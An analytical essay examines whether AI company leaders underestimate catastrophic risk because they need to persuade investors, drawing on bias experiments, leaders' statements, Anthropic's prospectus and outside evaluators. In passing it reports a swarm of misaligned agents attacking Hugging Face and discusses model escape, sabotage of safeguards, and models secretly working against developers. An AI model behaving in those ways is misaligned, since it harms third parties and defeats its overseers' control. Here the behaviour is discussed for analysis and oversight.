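An AI leader could die if she is wrong about the risk, which might also keep her belief closer to the truth. Häggström compares her to a taxi driver who offers to jump an opening drawbridge, saving five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car, including the driver. But the leader would bear only a tiny part of the total harm, while success could bring her great wealth and power. If people's beliefs respond to what they personally stand to lose and gain, as the earlier cost model assumes, she could come to greatly underestimate the risk.

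### Other convenient beliefs

Häggström concludes that AI leaders know about the risk, since they have discussed it so often. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, has put the chance of things going very badly at 10% to 25%. Häggström is wary of speculating about other people's psychology, but he suggests four reasons why leaders build AI anyway, and thinks all of them contribute. Leaders may think that somebody else will build it if they don't, that humanity will be better off if their company gets there first, or that they can handle the danger. They may also be responding to commercial incentives.

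Apart from the commercial incentives, these explanations are beliefs that let a leader carry on while admitting the danger. NDTV's *"AI Could Kill All Humans", Then Why Race To Build It* adds the belief that the benefits are worth the risk. Any of these beliefs could be true, but all would be useful to a leader who has to persuade people.

| Belief | What it lets her tell a worried recruit | Why it is hard to disprove |
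|---|---|---|
| The risk is lower if we build it | Joining us makes the world safer | Nobody can see what would have happened if a rival had won |
| Our safeguards will suffice | You can help us control it | Tests on today's models may not apply to stronger ones |
| It will happen anyway | Refusing to help would achieve nothing | Somebody would have to stop in order to find out |
| The benefits outweigh the risk | We could cure diseases and end poverty | The answer depends on values as well as forecasts |

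Someone who deceives herself in one of these ways may still give a high estimate of the risk. Suppose the evidence supports a 20% chance of catastrophe if a rival builds the most powerful AI first, and 19% if her company does, but she comes to believe that the figure for her company is 10%. If she and the rival are equally likely to win, her overall estimate falls only from 19.5% to 15%, and she still sounds alarmed. But she now has a much stronger reason to race, because she thinks winning would lower the risk by 10 points, when her evidence supports only 1 point.

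Cowen describes a similar conviction in Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI. Drawing on a forthcoming book by the journalist Kevin Roose, he argues that none of the three trusts the others with very powerful AI, and that each sincerely believes it would be best for the world if his own company won. He thinks they worry about safety but worry even more about losing the race. He considers it too cynical to say they only want money, because their selfish and altruistic motives happen to coincide.

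If each of the leaders thinks his company would be the safest winner, at least two are wrong. This would be overplacement, which became more common in Munich when people expected to persuade somebody. The Munich result applies more directly to the belief "we are the safest company" than to the belief "the risk is low". But the leaders could be making honest mistakes, or each could be right by his own standards if they want different things from AI. Their distrust of one another may also have a source other than pitching to investors. Häggström notes that distrust of DeepMind helped to inspire OpenAI, and that distrust of OpenAI later led to Anthropic and xAI. People who distrust the existing companies may be more likely to start new ones.

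Cowen says that any theory of these leaders has to explain their spending on computing power. Computing power is expensive, so buying it is better evidence of wanting to win than giving speeches is. But the spending does not show why they want to win, because a leader might spend just as much if she thinks the risk is low, thinks her company is the safest, or wants to be rich.

Some people in the industry dispute the belief that AI will happen anyway. According to SMARTmania, Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, argues that companies overstate their need to coordinate and could stop on their own. A leader who thinks stopping would achieve nothing has no reason to examine how to do it.

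An AI leader can also make the danger look smaller by judging one model at a time. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson would accept up to a 2% chance that AI development causes human extinction. Häggström, discussing this proposal, warns against applying such a limit separately to each release. If every release carried a 2% risk, the chance of surviving 35 of them would be 0.98³⁵, or about 49%. A leader could therefore be right that her next model is fairly safe but overlook the combined risk of all the releases.

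A few people go further and change their view of which outcomes would be bad. The journalist Jasmine Sun, who interviews AI researchers off the record, told Qureshi's audience about a man who thought superintelligent AIs deserved the future more than humans do. She does not think this view is common at AI companies.

### Critics need an audience too

Critics of AI companies also have something to gain from their message. A charity that warns of extinction needs donors, and its leaders have built their reputations on the warning. If they decided the risk was negligible, they could lose income, standing and friends. The need to persuade could raise their estimates of the risk, just as it could lower a chief executive's.

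Some critics have made sacrifices to speak out. Alexander reports that Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although this could have cost him $2 million in shares. His refusal is good evidence that he was sincere, but people can make sacrifices for mistaken beliefs. Becoming known for a warning also gives a person a new reason to keep believing it.

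Company leaders may well have more money at stake than their critics. That is a reason to give their reassurances less weight, but it isn't evidence about the size of the risk. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that a new system is dangerous, and knows that its maker would call it safe nine times out of ten whether or not it was. When the maker calls it safe, the listener should still think the chance is 10%.

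Punto Informatico's *Superintelligenza artificiale* reports that Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told viewers of the Palisade interviews to be suspicious of her because the company pays her. Viewers who take her advice have to judge her arguments and evidence for themselves, as they would with a critic who depends on donations.

### Who joins and who leaves

Selection could make an AI company more optimistic without changing anyone's mind, as it did at the battery founder's company, and its effects can be very large. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event (2026)* surveyed the audience before a Harvard event on AI risk. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction or a similar disaster was about 50%, compared with 5% among AI researchers in a 2023 survey. The two surveys worded the question slightly differently and AI advanced between them, but much of the gap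 probably arose because worried people were more likely to attend.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts how much they agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57.

This is only weak support for the idea that people believe what their jobs require. The gap between industry and academia is small enough to be due to chance, since only about 18 of the 111 respondents worked in industry, and the industry averages are all consistent with just 14 people having answered these questions. People in industry also disagreed more firmly than academics that safety work wastes time, which would be surprising if they were making excuses for moving fast. And Field's category covers AI engineers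 and researchers in general, so it provides little evidence about the heads of the leading companies.

The gap between safety researchers and academics is much larger, at 1.7 points. Most of the safety researchers had taken part in a fellowship on AI safety. People probably join these fellowships because they are already worried, but they may also learn more about the risk there. The same survey found that the least worried experts knew the least about AI safety concepts. They may be unworried simply because they know less, but they may also avoid reading about a danger they would rather not believe in.

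Some AI company employees who think the risk is high leave, and others stay. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 because he thought the companies were gambling with people's lives. His colleague Evan Hubinger stayed, although he put the chance of human extinction within ten years above 10%. In July, according to NDTV, hundreds of AI employees had signed an open letter calling for a slowdown.

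Selection may act more strongly on employees' belief that their work reduces the risk. If everyone followed Nanda's rule and left when they stopped believing this, all the remaining employees would believe it even if it were false. Their agreement would therefore give a leader no evidence about whether she was making the world safer.

Alexander argues that people inside AI companies are no more alarmed than people outside them, and cites the AI Impacts survey to show how worried researchers are. However, Portfolio notes that the survey probably under-represented researchers at the leading companies. The survey shows that many researchers without a stake in an AI company are worried, but it can't show whether working for one changes what people believe.

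### What each explanation predicts

Researchers would have to follow the same people before and after they took the job to find out whether the need to persuade leads them to believe the risk is low, because the possible explanations predict different changes in their beliefs.

| Explanation | A person's private estimate after taking the role | What would set it apart |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic self-deception | Falls without evidence that justifies the fall | The fall is largest among people who have to persuade outsiders |
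| Self-deception for comfort | Falls without evidence that justifies the fall | Engineers who never meet an outside audience shift just as much |
| Bluffing | Stays the same | Public statements become more reassuring than private ones |
| Honest error | Follows mistaken information | Correcting the information corrects the estimate, whatever the person's role |
| Selection | Stays the same | The company's average changes as people join and leave |

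A leader might lower her estimate of the risk because she has seen evidence that outsiders have not, such as evidence that a safeguard works better than she had feared. A lower estimate alone would therefore not show self-deception. Researchers could show the same evidence to people with no stake in the company and compare their estimates with hers.

Researchers should also ask leaders separately about the risk if their own company wins and the risk if a rival does. In the earlier example, the leader's overall estimate fell by less than 5 points, while her estimate for her own company fell by 9. Researchers who asked only about the overall risk would miss the larger shift. If the convenient belief is "the risk is lower if we build it", the gap between her two answers should widen after she takes the job.

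Paying people for accurate estimates of the risk of catastrophe would not work. Under the debaters' payment rule, if no catastrophe happens, someone who said 0% is certain to win the prize, while someone who said 20% has a 96% chance (1 − 0.2²). If everyone dies, nobody can collect the prize, so 0% is the most profitable answer whatever a person believes. Researchers could instead pay for forecasts that people will live to see tested, such as whether one of the company's models will break out of a test environment within the next year.

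## What have AI leaders said about the risk before and after they needed money?

Nobody has privately asked AI leaders how likely they think a catastrophe is, both before and after they started raising money. Their public statements are poor evidence of what they believe, because the people they need to persuade can hear them. But if needing money makes leaders believe that the risk is low, they should sound less worried once they depend on investors.

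The table covers five leaders. Sam Altman co-founded OpenAI in 2015. Dario Amodei worked there before co-founding Anthropic in 2021. Elon Musk helped found and fund OpenAI, left in 2018 and started xAI in 2023. Demis Hassabis co-founded DeepMind in 2010 and sold it to Google in 2014. Mark Zuckerberg has run Facebook, now Meta, since 2004. The table has no "before" statements for Hassabis and Zuckerberg, because the earliest statements given for them date from when they already ran companies that worked on AI.

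| | Earliest statement | 2023 | 2024–2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Altman** | February 2015: superhuman AI is "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" | January: the bad case is "lights out for all of us". November: does not think we will all go extinct | September 2024: publishes an essay on AI's future that does not mention extinction | September: agrees that the industry should slow down |
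| **Amodei** | October 2013: debates the danger of superintelligence with AI safety researchers | October: 10–25% chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe | September 2025: 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" | September: calls for slower progress |
| **Musk** | October 2014: AI is probably "our biggest existential threat" | March: signs a letter calling for a pause | March 2024: about a 10–20% chance that AI ends humanity | Testifies that AI could "kill us all"; in September, backs Amodei |
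| **Hassabis** | January 2015: signs a letter calling for research to keep AI beneficial | May: signs the statement on extinction risk | July 2025: the risk is "definitely non-zero", but he declines to give a number | September: backs Amodei |
| **Zuckerberg** | 2016: fear of an AI takeover is "more hysterical" than valid | Signs neither document | April 2024: nothing the field will build in the next year comes close to an existential risk | September: sees no need for an industry-wide slowdown |

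The statement that Hassabis signed in May 2023 came from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. It called in one sentence for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman and Amodei signed it too. Musk did not, but in March he had signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Neither document gave a probability, so someone could have signed both whether they thought the risk was 2% or 50%.

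### Estimates and tone

Only Amodei and Musk gave numbers. Amodei gave his range of 10% to 25% in a podcast interview, a few weeks after Amazon promised to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic. Two years later, he gave the 25% figure two weeks after Anthropic announced it had raised another $13 billion. In *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, Nolan (2026) treats the range as the chance that AI destroys humanity, but Amodei was describing the chance of any catastrophe on the scale of civilisation, including one caused by people misusing AI.

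Musk gave his estimate two months before xAI raised $6 billion. Attack of the Fanboy's *What Did Dario Amodei Say About Slowing Down AI Development?* still reported the same range in September 2026. So neither man's public estimate fell while his company was raising billions.

However, both men gave these numbers only after founding their companies. Amodei would have sounded worried both times even if his private estimate of the risk had fallen from 40% in 2013 to 20% in 2023. None of the five has published an estimate from before he led an AI company that could be compared with a later one. Five people are also too few to separate the effect of raising money from the effect of ten years of news about AI. All five succeeded, and founders whose warnings frightened investors away may never have become well known.

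Altman's tone changed the most. In May 2023 he asked US senators to create an agency that would license the most powerful models. In May 2025 he told senators that it would be "disastrous" to require government approval before a release. Between those statements, he stopped talking much about extinction, and OpenAI announced funding rounds of $6.6 billion and $40 billion. Strategic self-deception could explain this pattern, but so could bluffing. Altman may also have changed his mind for good reasons, since chatbots followed instructions better than many people had feared in 2015. He gave no percentage in any of these statements, so his estimate of the risk may not have changed.

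Amodei's record shows why a person's tone is a poor guide to their estimate of the risk. In October 2024 he published a long essay about how well AI could go, partly because people thought he was a pessimist. Less than a year later, he gave a risk estimate at the top of his earlier range.

Musk's attitude to the risk changed. When xAI launched a new model in July 2025, he said that AI would probably be good for humanity, and that even if it wasn't, he would "at least like to be alive to see it happen". He resembles the battery founder who still believes the risk is 10% but decides that 10% is acceptable.

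Zuckerberg has expressed the least concern, even though he has the least need for outside investors. Advertising pays for most of Meta's AI. If anything, he has become more cautious, writing in July 2025 that superintelligence would raise "novel safety concerns". A need for investors therefore does not explain his optimism, but a need to reassure officials might. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, Zuckerberg invited Musk to a meeting in 2014 to persuade him to tone down his warnings about AI, partly because he didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would harm the world.

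### Warnings from before the companies existed

Alexander uses the leaders' early statements to argue that they did not invent the danger to promote their companies. His most detailed example is Amodei, who did not yet work in technology at the time of the 2013 debate, which fills 62 pages. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, Amodei told an interviewer that he feared an arms race in which companies neglected safety, and that he hoped they would cooperate instead.

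That year Amodei also hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of AI laboratories. Hedley told the *New Yorker* that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept returning to how the company could raise more money and win. If Hedley remembers this correctly, Amodei was pressing his worries on colleagues who did not want to hear them, which is better evidence of sincerity than a public speech.

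Alexander's evidence refutes the claim that Amodei made up his warnings to sell Anthropic's products, but it doesn't show that his beliefs stayed the same once he had products to sell. Selection could also explain why the leaders of these companies sound worried, since people who took the danger seriously were more likely to start a laboratory devoted to building AI safely. The same explanation could apply to optimists. Alexander mentions Yann LeCun, one of the inventors of deep learning, who now runs a $3 billion AI company and says he isn't worried. LeCun had been dismissing the danger for years before he founded the company.

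Needing money can also raise a leader's estimate of the risk. In 2015 Altman was looking for people to back a nonprofit laboratory whose stated purpose was to make AI benefit humanity. Musk, who became its best-known backer, had already called AI a threat to human existence, so a high estimate of the risk was useful for persuading that audience. Ten years later, Altman needed tens of billions of dollars from ordinary investors and the goodwill of a government that disliked regulation. His statements described a high risk in 2015 and a lower one in 2025, as we would expect if his beliefs followed his audience. But he published his first warning about three months before he proposed the laboratory to Musk, which counts against this explanation of where his worry came from.

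### Emails and sworn testimony

Musk sued Altman and OpenAI in 2024 over the company's move away from its nonprofit aims, and lost in May 2026. The case made some of the founders' early emails public. In one from May 2015, Altman told Musk that stopping humanity from developing AI was almost certainly impossible, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first.

The email shows that Altman was already arguing that AI "will happen anyway" before OpenAI existed, so he cannot have got the idea from years of pitching the company. But the email was itself a pitch to the man whose support he wanted, so although it was confidential, it doesn't reveal what he thought when he had nobody to persuade.

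At the trial of his lawsuit against OpenAI, Musk said he feared a "Terminator outcome" in which AI goes rogue, according to Attack of the Fanboy. Lying under oath is a crime, which is a reason to believe him. But he also had a motive to say it, because he was accusing OpenAI of abandoning its original purpose, and his fear of AI helped to explain why he had given OpenAI money.

### The turn of September 2026

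In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. On 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay calling on the industry to improve its models more slowly. He writes that he changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and because the attack had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents would do. He worried that within six to twelve months, such a swarm could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

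Amodei wrote that slowing down had made "little sense" in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He now proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies in democracies coordinate their pace, and that governments seek a wider agreement with authoritarian states. His public position on policy had changed, but he gave no new probability for the risk.

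Altman agreed the same day and said OpenAI had been discussing the issue for weeks. Musk wrote, "Dario is right." Hassabis also said he supported a slower pace, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* But Musk later added that research itself was unlikely to slow, although companies could hold back new capabilities from the public, as Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports.

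It is also hard to tell how much Altman and Musk gave up by supporting Amodei's call. In an interview quoted in Zee News' *It can take over the internet* (2026), Altman said that it would be "ill-advised" for OpenAI to go public in 2026, given everything happening with safety. International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call* notes that OpenAI's finance chief had told staff a month earlier to expect a listing in 2027 at the earliest, so Altman may have given up very little. If so, his statement is weaker evidence that he was worried than giving up a share sale worth billions would be. The same article notes that Anthropic is a major customer for Musk's data centres, which gives Musk a reason to be friendly.

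If these leaders had been deceiving themselves about the risk, we would expect them to explain the attack away. Amodei could have blamed a rival, but he wrote that every company should act as though the attack had happened to it, and that similar but less severe incidents had occurred at Anthropic. This suggests that a leader who needs money can still respond to strong evidence. But the attack was public, and researchers were resigning over safety. By September, a leader who sounded relaxed might have lost the trust of staff and officials, so the need to persuade may also have been a reason to warn about the risk.

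### Zuckerberg's answer

Zuckerberg disagreed on 15 September, arguing that each company should slow down when its own models require it, without waiting for the others. As an example, he said Meta had delayed its Muse model "for several months to focus on safety and security" (Mathur, 2026, *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*). He also favoured independent evaluators and said companies should spend most of their computing power on products for people rather than on a race towards self-improving AI.

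Zuckerberg expects companies to behave well because people will not want agents that ignore their instructions and because companies are liable for the harm they cause. Hindustan Times' *Zuckerberg rejects calls to slow AI boom* quotes him as saying that "any lab that doesn't focus on alignment will fall behind".

This is convincing for failures that customers notice, because someone whose agent deletes her files will switch to another company. But a criminal whose agent attacks a hospital on his orders has no reason to switch, and the hospital isn't the customer. Liability covers some of this harm, but no company could pay for a catastrophe, and after human extinction nobody would be left to sue.

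Believing that competition will keep AI safe is convenient for someone who wants to avoid outside limits on his company. But Zuckerberg has played down the danger for at least ten years, so there is no sign in his record that a new need to persuade people changed his mind.

### What Anthropic told its shareholders

Before a company first sells shares to the American public, it must file a prospectus that describes the risks to its business. Anthropic submitted a confidential draft in June (Anthropic, 2026) and published its prospectus on 26 October. The prospectus covers catastrophe risk, which investors could previously read about in an essay.

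Anthropic warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledged that people within the company shared this concern. According to Nolan, it added that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic accident. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the company also wrote that its models could "resist shutdown".

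Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* counts 93 pages of risks out of 335 for Anthropic, compared with 38 out of more than 250 for Musk's SpaceX. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, puts Anthropic's risk section at 69,800 words. Quantinuum, a quantum-computing company, came second with 50,400, so the length of a risk section is weak evidence of fear of extinction.

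A prospectus is weak evidence of what executives believe. Shareholders can sue over risks that a company failed to mention, so lawyers have good reason to include a danger even if the chief executive thinks it is unlikely. An executive could sign the same warning about extinction whether they put the risk at 0.1% or 25%.

Anthropic's wording of the danger may be more informative. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) quotes the company warning of existential risks if people do not develop and deploy AI "responsibly". Since Anthropic presents itself as the responsible developer, investors could read this as a warning about its competitors. But Anthropic also told them that its own efforts to reduce the risks might fail.

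The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who follows AI safety closely, thinks Anthropic was trying to sound like a normal company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complains that the company mentioned existential risk only briefly and played down the danger "quite a lot". He also reads the business plan as depending on self-improving AI, with Anthropic expecting to lose to its rivals without it. Six weeks earlier, Amodei had written that companies should pursue self-improving AI "very carefully, if at all".

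Both statements could be sincere, because a technology can be dangerous for everyone and also necessary for a company that wants to keep up. But readers of the essay learned mainly about the danger, while buyers of the shares also learned that Anthropic's success depended on the technology. This looks like tailoring a message to its audience, which people can do without deceiving themselves.

The warnings did not put investors off. DMNews' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion and that its shares closed 17% above the offer price on their first day, 19 November. This fits the earlier argument that a risk of extinction gives investors little reason to choose another investment. The demand for shares doesn't show that the warnings attracted anyone, because investors also knew that Anthropic's revenue was growing very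 fast.

### Do warnings sell the product?

Many people suspect that AI leaders' warnings about risk serve a commercial purpose. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, describes readings of the September essay that range from a marketing ploy before the share sale to a proposal that does not go nearly far enough. Quartz had already called Amodei's January essay on the dangers of powerful AI partly a "positioning statement". The State of AI argues that talk of existential risk did Anthropic little harm for five years and helped set its products apart.

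In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that many people joined Anthropic because they associated it with some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He presents this as a way to make rivals behave better, but it also helps Anthropic hire.

The theory fits investors and officials less well. Mowshowitz found that the prospectus played down the danger, though it would have been a good place for more talk of extinction if such talk sold shares. According to Alberto, President Trump rejected the slowdown. Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang don't try to frighten people either, which is odd if doing so is good for business in general. Huang, who sells most of the industry's chips, has said that AI companies should "run as fast as they can" (Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*).

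The suspicion is stronger when applied to the remedy. Amodei wrote that a coordinated slowdown would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". If every company slows down together, the leaders stay ahead, so the proposal would hurt Anthropic's commercial position much less than pausing alone would. Anthropic promised to admit outside evaluators whatever its rivals did, but Mowshowitz concludes that it won't slow down alone. The proposal could still be sincere, because someone who feared a race would also want everyone to slow down together. Stopping alone might hand the lead to somebody more careless.

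### Growing faith in one's own safeguards

Warnings that stay the same after a leader needs money are evidence against the simplest form of the hypothesis, that leaders who need money come to believe the risk is low. These leaders may still have come to hold other convenient beliefs, especially that their own company can handle the danger.

Musk launched xAI in July 2023, four months after he had signed the letter calling for a pause. He planned to build an AI that tried to understand the universe, and he said at the launch that this would be the safest kind because it would find humanity more interesting than a world without people.

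Amodei set out his own view at the end of November 2026, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading. In the second part of his essay, he rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He says the risks depend on what developers and governments do, and that "we can make them very small" with the right choices. He also argues that a company that makes such choices can make the total risk lower than if it did not exist.

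This is compatible with his estimate of 10% to 25%, which allows for the possibility that people will make the wrong choices. But an overall estimate can hide growing faith in safeguards, as it did for the leader who came to trust her own company too much, and it may not change at all if bad news offsets that faith. Suppose a leader thinks careful and careless development are equally likely, and puts the risk at 10% if developers are careful and 30% if they are careless. Her overall estimate is 20%. Over the next few years, alarming incidents lead her to raise the figure for careless development to 39%, and she talks herself into lowering the figure for careful development to 1%. Her overall estimate is still 20%, although she now trusts careful developers like herself far more.

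People disagree about whether Amodei is too confident. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Lifland (2026) replies on behalf of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks such a slowdown would probably require an international agreement. He doubts that researchers are only a year or two away from knowing how to align superintelligent AI. Lifland also has an audience to persuade, and neither man can yet prove the other wrong.

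It is also unclear whether Amodei's confidence has grown. He writes that before he founded Anthropic, he had already come to see the risk as something people could control. If so, he didn't acquire the belief by raising money for the company. But he was describing his earlier views from memory, after years of explaining to investors and recruits why Anthropic should exist. He could have misremembered any earlier doubts, as Conway and Ross's students misremembered their earlier skills. Records from the time would be better evidence. In 2017 he hoped companies would cooperate, which is compatible with faith in safeguards but doesn't show how much he had.

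Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Its decision to continue therefore depends on its leaders believing that AI can be built safely, which is the belief they would find hardest to give up.

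## What keeps a persuader's beliefs accurate?

Warning people about a bias rarely removes it. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, recall that people in a mock lawsuit who were told that each side tends to overrate its own case were just as biased as those who weren't told, and settled no more often. They expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think they were immune themselves. Bigger prizes for accuracy and an hour of listening to the other side also did little to reduce the debaters' bias. Some other remedies have worked better, at least in the laboratory.

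### Estimating before taking a side

In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995) varied when people learned which side of a lawsuit they were on. Pairs of students received the same file about a collision between a car and a motorcycle. One played the plaintiff, who was suing for $100,000, and the other played the defendant. They tried to agree on a payment while legal fees mounted. If they failed, the plaintiff got the amount a judge had awarded after reading the same file. Before negotiating, each student guessed the judge's award and could earn a bonus for a close guess.

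Among students who learned their role before reading the file, plaintiffs guessed about $18,500 more than defendants, and 28% of the pairs failed to settle. Among those who learned their role only after reading, the gap was about $7,000, small enough to be due to chance, and 6% of the pairs failed to settle.

The difference in settlement rates is more informative because both groups knew their sides and had the same amount at stake by the time they negotiated, so the wish to win cannot explain it. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, conclude that the bias comes from evaluating information selectively. A student who already knows she is playing the defendant looks for holes in the plaintiff's testimony as she reads it.

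Gneezy, Saccardo and colleagues found a similar effect among advisers in *Bribing the Self* (2020). Some advisers compared the products after learning which one would earn them a commission, and others compared them before. Those who knew about the commission first were more likely to recommend the product that paid it. The others had already formed a view, and would have had to knowingly go against it to earn the commission.

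These results suggest that the battery founder should write down her estimate of the fire risk before she writes her pitch. But she has known which side she is on since she started the company. Babcock and colleagues acknowledge the same problem with real collisions, where the people involved know from the outset whether they will sue or defend. The Munich contestants also became more confident merely from expecting to persuade somebody, before they had made any claim. The founder's first estimate could therefore already be too low. Recording it would give her a figure to compare with later ones, but this would protect her only against any further shift caused by preparing the pitch.

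She can do better with evidence that has not arrived yet. Before a fire test, she could write that a failure would raise her estimate from 5% to 12% and that a pass would lower it to 3%. If the test fails, she will find it harder to blame the rig. Her engineers could also grade test results without knowing which design the company wants to build. This is closer to reading the file before learning one's role. Similarly, staff at an AI company could judge records of a model's behaviour without knowing whether it is due for release.

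### Listing the weaknesses of one's own case

Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff tried a remedy for people who already have a side. They gave the same lawsuit to 49 pairs of business students. After the students had read the file, the researchers gave 23 of the pairs a short note. In it, they told the students that disputants are often surprised by the judge's ruling because they have not thought carefully about the weaknesses in their own case, and asked them to list those weaknesses.

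| | No list (26 pairs) | List of weaknesses (23 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff's guess minus defendant's guess | $21,783 | $4,676 |
| Pairs that failed to settle | 35% | 4% |
| Average legal costs | $27,308 | $13,478 |

Listing weaknesses clearly reduced the students' self-serving bias, but some of it may have remained. The researchers say none did, which is too strong because the margin of error around the $4,676 runs from about −$7,000 to $17,000. The note also told students what the experimenters expected, and some may have adjusted their guesses to fit. Still, the earlier warning about the bias had no effect, so writing the list probably mattered.

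Babcock and colleagues review other experiments with similar results. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) reduced overconfidence by having people list arguments against their own predictions. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) found that people stopped judging evidence in a biased way when they had to consider the opposite view.

The remedy may be weaker outside the classroom. In a later study, practising lawyers set goals for their own cases, and those who first thought of reasons they might fall short were no better at predicting whether they would succeed. The lawyers are more like the founder than the students are, because they had real clients and cases to win.

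Nobody else saw the students' lists, so an honest list could not help an opponent. But investors who sue the founder after a fire could use her list as evidence that she knew about the danger. She therefore has a legal reason not to write down the doubts that would keep her belief accurate.

### Giving the estimate to someone else

The judge in the mock lawsuit had nothing to gain from a high or low award. A company could copy this arrangement by having a colleague estimate the risk while the founder raises the money. The founder would then give investors her colleague's figure, so her own belief would matter less.

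The evidence for having different people persuade and judge is mostly indirect. At the debating tournaments, adjudicators, who had no side, held beliefs between those of the two teams. Chen and Gesche's advisers kept recommending the risky gamble after their bonus had ended. This suggests that the two jobs need different people, since a founder who has just pitched a company may not be able to judge it neutrally.

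The estimator also has to remain independent of the persuader. If she sees only the founder's summaries, she will miss whatever the founder left out. If she owns shares in the company, she has her own reason to hope that the plant is safe. Even without shares, she may pick up her coworkers' confidence, as people did in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues. She should see the raw test reports and give her figure directly to the board.

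Employees who fear losing their jobs may hesitate to bring their leaders bad news. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (November 2026) reported that OpenAI had fired three employees who worked on safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two outside groups that investigated the attack on Hugging Face. Whatever the reason for these dismissals, they may make other employees afraid to speak up.

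A founder may not want an independent estimator, because if she quotes a colleague's estimate of 10%, she could lose the investor to a rival who sincerely believes the figure is 1%. Independent estimates are therefore easier to sustain if investors or regulators require them of every company.

### Forecasts that events soon correct

A scored forecast states the probability of an event before anyone knows the outcome, and a fixed rule then compares that probability with what happened. The debaters' payment rule, which penalised the square of the error, is an example.

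A decade without a fire would provide little evidence about the founder's 1% estimate. Suppose instead that she gives each of 50 battery units a 1% chance of overheating in the next month, when the true chance is 10% and the units overheat independently. She would expect at most one to overheat but would see about five. The chance that none overheat, which would let her keep her illusion, is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.

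Quick feedback is not always enough, since Van Zant's advisers kept exaggerating even though they lost business by doing so. Babcock and colleagues write that litigants would probably have to lose many cases before they blamed their own judgement rather than unfair judges, and that even experienced negotiators and trial lawyers may be biased. The founder should therefore define "overheat" in advance, and someone else should record the results.

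A forecast of an AI catastrophe gets even less feedback, since perhaps nobody would survive to score it. But the leader of an AI company could forecast many smaller events, such as how many serious incidents her company will record in the next three months, what share of planted attacks its monitoring will catch, or whether outside testers will get a model to sabotage its own safeguards.

Such events may be common enough to test a leader's predictions. California sued OpenAI in November, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". Even if a court accepts only some of the 80, a leader who had expected two or three would have learned something about her judgement.

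A leader can forecast small events well and still misjudge the risk of a large one. Suppose a powerful model has a 50% chance of escaping, and an escape has a 20% chance of leading to catastrophe, so the overall risk is 10%. A leader who is right about escapes but puts the second chance at 2% will estimate the overall risk at 1%, and her score for forecasting escapes will not reveal the mistake.

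### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with the kind of access employees have. In principle, this separates estimating from persuading. How well it works depends on who selects the evaluators, what they see, who learns the result and whether the result can stop a project.

Anthropic's arrangement with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, began in October. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have desks at Anthropic and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, but they can't access customer data, legally privileged material or the design of its models.

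On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR will examine OpenAI's largest training run based on trial and reward. Apollo Research will look for models that secretly work against their developers, and Transluce will check whether OpenAI's tests detect problems such as deception. Goodfire will study models' inner workings, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

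| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who selects the evaluator?** | Anthropic | OpenAI | OpenAI, which also approves each staff member |
| **Who sees the result?** | The public, except for narrowly defined redactions that METR may openly dispute | The public, except for confidential information | The public, but only for released models; a board committee sees everything |
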